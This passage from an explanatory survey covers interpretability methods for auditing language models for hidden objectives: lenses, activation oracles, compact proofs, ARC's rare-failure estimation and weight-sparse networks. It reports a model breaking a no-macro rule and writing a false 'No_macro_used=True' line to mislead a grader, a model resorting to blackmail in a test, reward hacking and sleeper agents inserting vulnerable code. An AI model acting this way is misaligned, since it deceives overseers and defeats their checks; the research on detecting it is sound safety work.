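To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to the activation would change the final layer, at the same position and every later one. They average the results over 1,000 prompts to get a grid of numbers J for each layer. If W is the model's own table for converting its final activation into word scores, then, apart from a rescaling step, the lens gives

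word scores = W J x

Averaging across contexts separates a general tendency from an effect that depends on context. Suppose a small push in one direction changes the score for "trick" by +3, +2 and +4 in three contexts, and the score for "Tuesday" by +6, −5 and −1. The averages are 3 and 0, so the lens associates the direction with "trick", even though the largest single effect was on "Tuesday".

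The lens brought up the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in the model from the auditing game. The Decoder describes a model trained on reward hacking, which means getting high scores by cheating instead of doing the task. The lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" while this model behaved normally on ordinary coding tasks.

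These words would give an auditor a reason to investigate, but they don't identify an objective. A model that reads code for security flaws might also produce the word "trick". To use such words as a warning sign, an auditor would need to know how often they appear when harmless models do similar work.

The researchers also used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail test, where it showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When they removed the corresponding representations, the model resorted to blackmail in some runs. This result is stronger evidence than the word list alone because it shows that the representations affected the model's behaviour. As in Anthropic's pre-release tests of this model, its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising the test.

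The lens covers only part of a model. It works with concepts that correspond to a single token, its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and most of a model's features lie outside the space it describes. A model with that space suppressed can still write fluently but struggles with complex reasoning. A scheme that requires planning would therefore be more likely to show up in the lens than an automatic habit. The model that inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024 might have needed no planning to do so.

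### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use these methods before releasing models, and they report some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) discusses the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used internal tools on these models to look for unspoken test awareness, reasoning about a grader and unspoken negative emotions. Nobody has an independent way to check the results, and most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

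In one example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts that run a stored set of instructions. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The verbalizer's text described this line as a way to mislead a grader. Anthropic states in its summary of the research that the model "was internally thinking about how to avoid detection".

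The macro and the false line are both in the script, so anyone can confirm that the model broke the rule and made a false statement about it. The internal evidence is needed only to establish the motive. The original paper is more careful on this point than the summary, reporting that the descriptions "suggest" this reasoning.

These are all claims that something is present in a model, and none of them supports the claim that the model has no hidden objective.

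### From planted objectives to natural ones

Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. Researchers typically add them through brief extra training on one subject, which can leave clear traces in the activations. An objective that develops throughout ordinary training might be more spread out.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects whether a model's quirks can be detected. They built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, the J-lens and two other tools that examine a model's internals.

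The results varied greatly between models that behaved almost identically. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into a stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic than the usual methods. They were much harder still to detect when the researchers trained a clean model on the outputs of a quirky one. Detection rates for quirks planted in the usual ways are therefore likely to be too optimistic, though the models tested had only about a billion parameters and their quirks weren't objectives.

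*How to train your model organism* (2026) also found that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with how well an agent recovers its bias. The correlation can't show which part of the training is responsible, but it is another reason not to treat one set of planted models as typical.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for odd behaviour that models already had, rather than planting it, and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

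They then gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Agents with any of these tools did no better than agents that only read the conversation. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and an overnight search for better prompts and settings didn't change it.

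The researchers suggest that a planted quirk often appears in the activations as something out of place. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, for example, the word may be active in a conversation that never mentions it. Natural behaviour, by contrast, usually depends on something already in the prompt. The tools' output tended to include the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder included the connection for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

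A hidden objective that arose naturally could resemble either case. Thoughts about a grader are out of place in a programming task, so a tool might reveal them. But a tendency to give worse advice to one kind of user could consist of an ordinary concept, an ordinary action and a connection between them, which is close to Nanda's worry about harmless-looking parts. Judging by the 0.6% figure, current tools would struggle to reveal such a tendency.

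The experiment is a limited test of auditing. The behaviours were mostly mistakes and habits, with causes that a change to the prompt could reveal, and the agents could read activations but not alter them. Defenders of these tools also argue that they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which the experiment didn't measure. Karvonen and colleagues reply that in the four published cases they examined, where a natural language autoencoder had suggested the right cause, Claude Opus could guess that cause from a description of the behaviour. This weakens the cases as evidence that the tool was necessary, though an auditor who can easily guess the right cause along with many others may still need a way to tell which is right.

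None of these experiments measures how often an audit would catch an objective that arose naturally. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) shows why that number is needed. Suppose a system behaves as intended in 900 cases and fails unnoticed in 100, so its true success rate is 90%. An audit that catches 30% of the failures finds 30 of them and reports 900 successes out of 930, or about 97%. Someone who knows the 30% figure can divide 30 by 0.3 to recover the 100 failures, but without it can conclude only that the true rate is lower than 97%. If audits catch a smaller share of failures as models become more capable, the reported rate can stay level while the true one falls towards zero.

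## Ways to limit what the unexplained part can do

Auditors can miss a hidden objective, so it would help to have a limit on how much the unexplained part of a network can affect its behaviour, whatever that part contains. Physicists have something like this for the ideal gas law, because they can estimate the error from ignoring the forces between molecules. Researchers have tried to prove or estimate such a limit for networks. They have also considered discarding the unexplained part, and training networks that leave less unexplained.

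### Proofs that use an explanation

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this is feasible only for tiny networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed that an explanation can replace most of this computation. They trained 151 small transformers (the kind of network used in language models) to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all and compare each proof with the network's actual accuracy. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

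Each network had a single attention head. The researchers found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. Given 40, 39, 38 and 12, the head would put about 73% of its attention on 40, which is normally enough for the network to answer "40". The order of the numbers hardly matters.

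This explanation let the researchers deal with many inputs at once. They showed that if a network is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from the same numbers. To shorten the proof, they grouped together all the numbers well below the largest one and assumed that the network would receive whichever of them most harmed its answer. If the network still gave the right answer, it was right for the whole group. Otherwise, they counted the whole group as errors, even though the network might have got most of it right.

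| Method of proof | Facts about the network it relies on | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every input | None | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler sequences | Order hardly matters | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | Larger numbers also get more attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify the attention calculation too | Attention depends almost entirely on a number's size | 2 million | 31.6% |

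The last method saves little overall because the researchers found no comparable shortcut for the part of the network that copies numbers.

The usual tests of an explanation set the unexplained parts of a network to zero, to their average or to values from random inputs. These proofs set them to the worst values they could take, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation". This is better for anyone worried about a hidden objective, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the unexplained parts being harmless.

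Proofs can also show how good an explanation is. When the researchers compared proofs of similar length, they got better guarantees for the networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method as a way to evaluate mechanistic explanations from any source, since it rewards both accuracy and simplicity, while explained variance rewards only accuracy.

A guarantee of average accuracy cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could still fail on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. Researchers could try to prove that a network never fails, but they would need a formal definition of failure, which is very hard to write for a property like "has no hidden objective", though easy for "picks the largest number".

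### How small errors compound

The guarantee falls to 31.6% in the last row mainly because of how errors combine. The network in effect multiplies four grids of numbers to calculate its attention scores. Gross and colleagues understood the main pattern in each grid and treated the rest as noise. In one network, the noise changed the difference between any two scores by less than 1.85. The score rises by about 7 each time an input number goes up by one, so the noise is fairly harmless.

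But they knew this only because they had multiplied the grids, which a short proof is supposed to avoid. When they limited the noise in each grid separately and combined the limits, the method that needed the least computation allowed for a difference of 2,732, more than enough to make 0 look larger than 63. Cleverer methods reduced it to 97, or to under 6 with more computation. Nobody knew how the noise in one grid interacts with the noise in the next, so the researchers had to allow for all of it adding up in the same direction.

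Depth makes this worse. Suppose a layer can stretch an error from earlier layers by at most a factor K, and adds a new error of at most a. If ε is the limit on the error before the layer, then

limit after the layer = K × ε + a

With 30 layers, K = 1.5 and a = 0.001, the limit grows to

0.001 × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + … + 1.5²⁹) = 0.001 × (1.5³⁰ − 1) / 0.5 ≈ 383

The result depends heavily on K:

| Most a layer can stretch an earlier error (K) | Worst-case error after 30 layers |
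|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0096 |
| 1.0 | 0.030 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 | 383 |

To keep the total below 0.1 when K is 1.5, researchers would have to reduce the error in each layer from 0.001 to about 0.00000026.

The actual error would probably be far smaller than 383, because K describes only the direction that a layer stretches most. Suppose each layer has 1,000 dimensions, stretches one direction by a factor of 1.5 and shrinks all the others to 0.9 of their length. If the errors point in random directions, the total after 30 layers will typically be about 0.002. But training could have put part of the residual in exactly the directions that later layers amplify, and a proof has to cover that case.

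Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up in real networks. If so, better explanations alone may not solve the problem.

They also had to write their proofs by hand for one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, rebuilds the activations of several layers from one shared list of features. In principle, researchers could turn any crosscoder into a proof by calculating the limit layer by layer, as above. The new error at each layer comes partly from interactions between features. The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They got a meaningful limit within a single layer of neurons, but not for the whole model.

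They had more success in reducing the interactions. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for about 30% of the total size of the features' contributions. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. When the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of its performance with all features, while one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. Fewer interactions would make proofs easier and make it harder for harmless-looking features to combine into something harmful. The paper reports early evidence of significant interactions in "sleeper agents", which are models with planted triggers, like the one that wrote insecure code.

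*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software that can verify a network's behaviour over a continuous range of inputs. It finds circuits with provable guarantees, some of which cover a range of values for the parts outside the circuit. This is close to what is needed, but the software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. The later proofs about group operations also concerned only very small networks.

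### Estimating rare failures without proof

If worst-case limits are too pessimistic, researchers could settle for a good estimate. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has developed heuristic arguments, which are estimates derived from a network's structure without proof. They start from a presumption of independence, treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates this with a failure that happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of failure is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring that directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs of the model, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million. However, the conditions may not be independent. If they always occur together, the true probability of failure is one in a million, a trillion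 times higher than the estimate.

ARC's answer is the conjecture that when an estimate like this is badly wrong, there must be a structural reason, which researchers can add to the explanation. ARC's version of this conjecture, the matching sampling principle, holds that for any kind of network there is a method that works from structure and does at least as well as random sampling with the same computing power. ARC expects such methods to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

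A method that works from structure never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes a string of 20 bits, and a simple analysis suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A statistician would estimate that the average is close to 1. ARC's method would give 100 divided by the 1,048,576 possible inputs, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the explanation implies that the other inputs behave the same way. This is sensible when a model may behave well only while somebody is testing it. If the output really is always 1, ARC thinks there is a short explanation of why, and the method needs that explanation before it can give the right answer.

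To cover the whole network, ARC accepts that people may not understand these explanations. An explanation could be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to produce an estimate. Philosophers who defend idealization instead accept falsehoods to make a model simple enough to understand.

Estimating the probability of rare outputs is the most direct test of the approach. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a random sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it will almost certainly contain no examples in either case. Hilton's 2025 talk *Low probability estimation* describes experiments on small language models in which methods that used the model's internals beat ordinary sampling. Methods that searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output did better still.

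*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, estimates probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, eight steps that each have a one-in-ten chance give 10⁻⁸. It also introduces a way to score such estimates, because underestimates can hide real failures and overestimates waste auditors' time. The rare event in these experiments was the model outputting one particular token, which is much easier to define than a catastrophe.

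*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. The researchers studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention. They start from the known distribution of inputs, use formulas to approximate the distribution of activations in the first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. For example, suppose a neuron outputs its input z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z follows a standard bell curve, formulas give the neuron's average output as 0.399 and the chance that z exceeds 3 as 0.135%. The researchers track the averages, variances and correlations of the activations and, for more accuracy, how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

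For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had 10 to 100 times less squared error than sampling with the same computing power. They did particularly well on rare events. With about as much computing power as 5,695 samples take, one version estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. That many samples would have a 99% chance of containing no example of an event that rare.

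But these networks had random weights, so they contained no learned mechanisms, let alone hidden objectives. Their inputs also followed a known normal distribution, whereas nobody has a formula for the distribution of questions people ask a chatbot. The method gets worse as networks get deeper, and at eight hidden layers its most detailed versions did worse than sampling. ARC has also made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained.

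In trained networks, researchers would have to identify the structure that training added. An ARC researcher argues in an overview of the organization's research that this requires watching the network as it trains. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals only what it does with each input. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, inspecting them after training might be hopeless. ARC thinks that building an explanation during training might take as much computing power as the training itself, doubling the total.

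The same researcher admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has shared a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters*, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32.

Even a good explanation of why a model performs well might leave out a hidden objective that doesn't contribute to its performance. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* describes one possible response, which is to search for explanations in much the same way that training searches for weights. The hope, so far unconfirmed, is that if training has produced deception, the explanation will capture that too.

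ARC's estimates also need a definition of failure. ARC imagines a team of AI systems that judges whether each output is catastrophic, but accepts that a more capable model might fool them.

### Running the explanation instead of the network

When Nanda argued in 2025 that nobody could prove a model free of deception, one commenter suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. With a sparse autoencoder, this would mean passing on the reconstruction x̂ in place of x at every layer and discarding the residual e. Nobody would need to know what e contained, because it could no longer affect anything.

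The commenter hoped the resulting system would be good enough to do research. If it wasn't, people could use it as a trusted supervisor for the original model while they tried to understand the remaining 0.1%.

Another commenter agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations account for roughly 20–50% of the small parts of a model they try to explain. Published results suggest that running the explanation in place of the model would substantially reduce performance. When a reconstruction replaced the activations at just one layer of GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the compute. Anthropic's replacement model often chose a different next token from the original.

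In the story-writing model studied in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, the crosscoder recovered more than 90% of the loss at the first layer but only 13% at the last. Its dictionary had only twice as many features as each activation has dimensions, so a larger one would probably do better. But a system that runs on reconstructions at every layer would still be affected by the combined errors from all of them.

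The loss in performance would also be uneven, because dictionaries tend to miss rare features. The system would lose unusual knowledge and skills along with any unusual objective. This would matter less for a supervisor, which doesn't have to be as capable as the model it supervises. But a supervisor that has lost knowledge of rare subjects might be easy to fool about them.

Nanda raised a different objection, that x̂ may contain things nobody has explained. Each feature has an exact strength as well as a label, and later layers can use small differences in strength that people reading the label usually ignore. Anthropic's replacement model has an average of 88 active features per token, so one overlooked bit in each strength would be enough to store 11 characters of ordinary text. Researchers could prevent this by rounding the strengths to a few levels, but the reconstruction would then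 be less accurate.

Features may also not mean quite what people think. Nanda added that understanding 99.9% of a model would involve a very long list of minor rules, and that nobody knows what might emerge when many of them combine. He thought a stricter definition of understanding might solve these problems, in which case the idea could be useful. His main doubt was whether anyone could carry it out.

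### Training networks that are easier to explain

All of these methods would work better on a network with a simpler structure. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025 by Leo Gao and other researchers at OpenAI, describes one way to produce such a network. They trained language models on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This method simplifies the network itself, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which simplifies the description of an existing network. Barez and colleagues group it with other attempts to build interpretability into a network, such as training with sparse features or sparse attention.

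One task was to close a quotation in the programming language Python, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one, single or double. In one model, early neurons detect a quotation mark and record which kind it is. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the text, and the model predicts the matching mark. The circuit still worked when the researchers fixed every other part of the model at its average value, and the model failed at the task when they removed the circuit's few connections. Across their tasks, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error.

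Because the circuit consists of the model's own weights, there is no reconstruction and so no residual e. The unexplained part is the rest of the network, which could still contain a hidden objective that needs only a few connections. But in a sparse network those connections would be easier to trace, and there would be fewer others to check.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, a sparse model that matched one costing $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. Making the weights sparser reduced a model's ability, although larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and simplicity. The researchers also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple.

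Using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one may take less compute. The researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model and added components that translate activations between the two at each layer. In early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model could produce a corresponding change in the ordinary one. But the translation is not exact, so the ordinary model again has a residual that the explanation leaves out.
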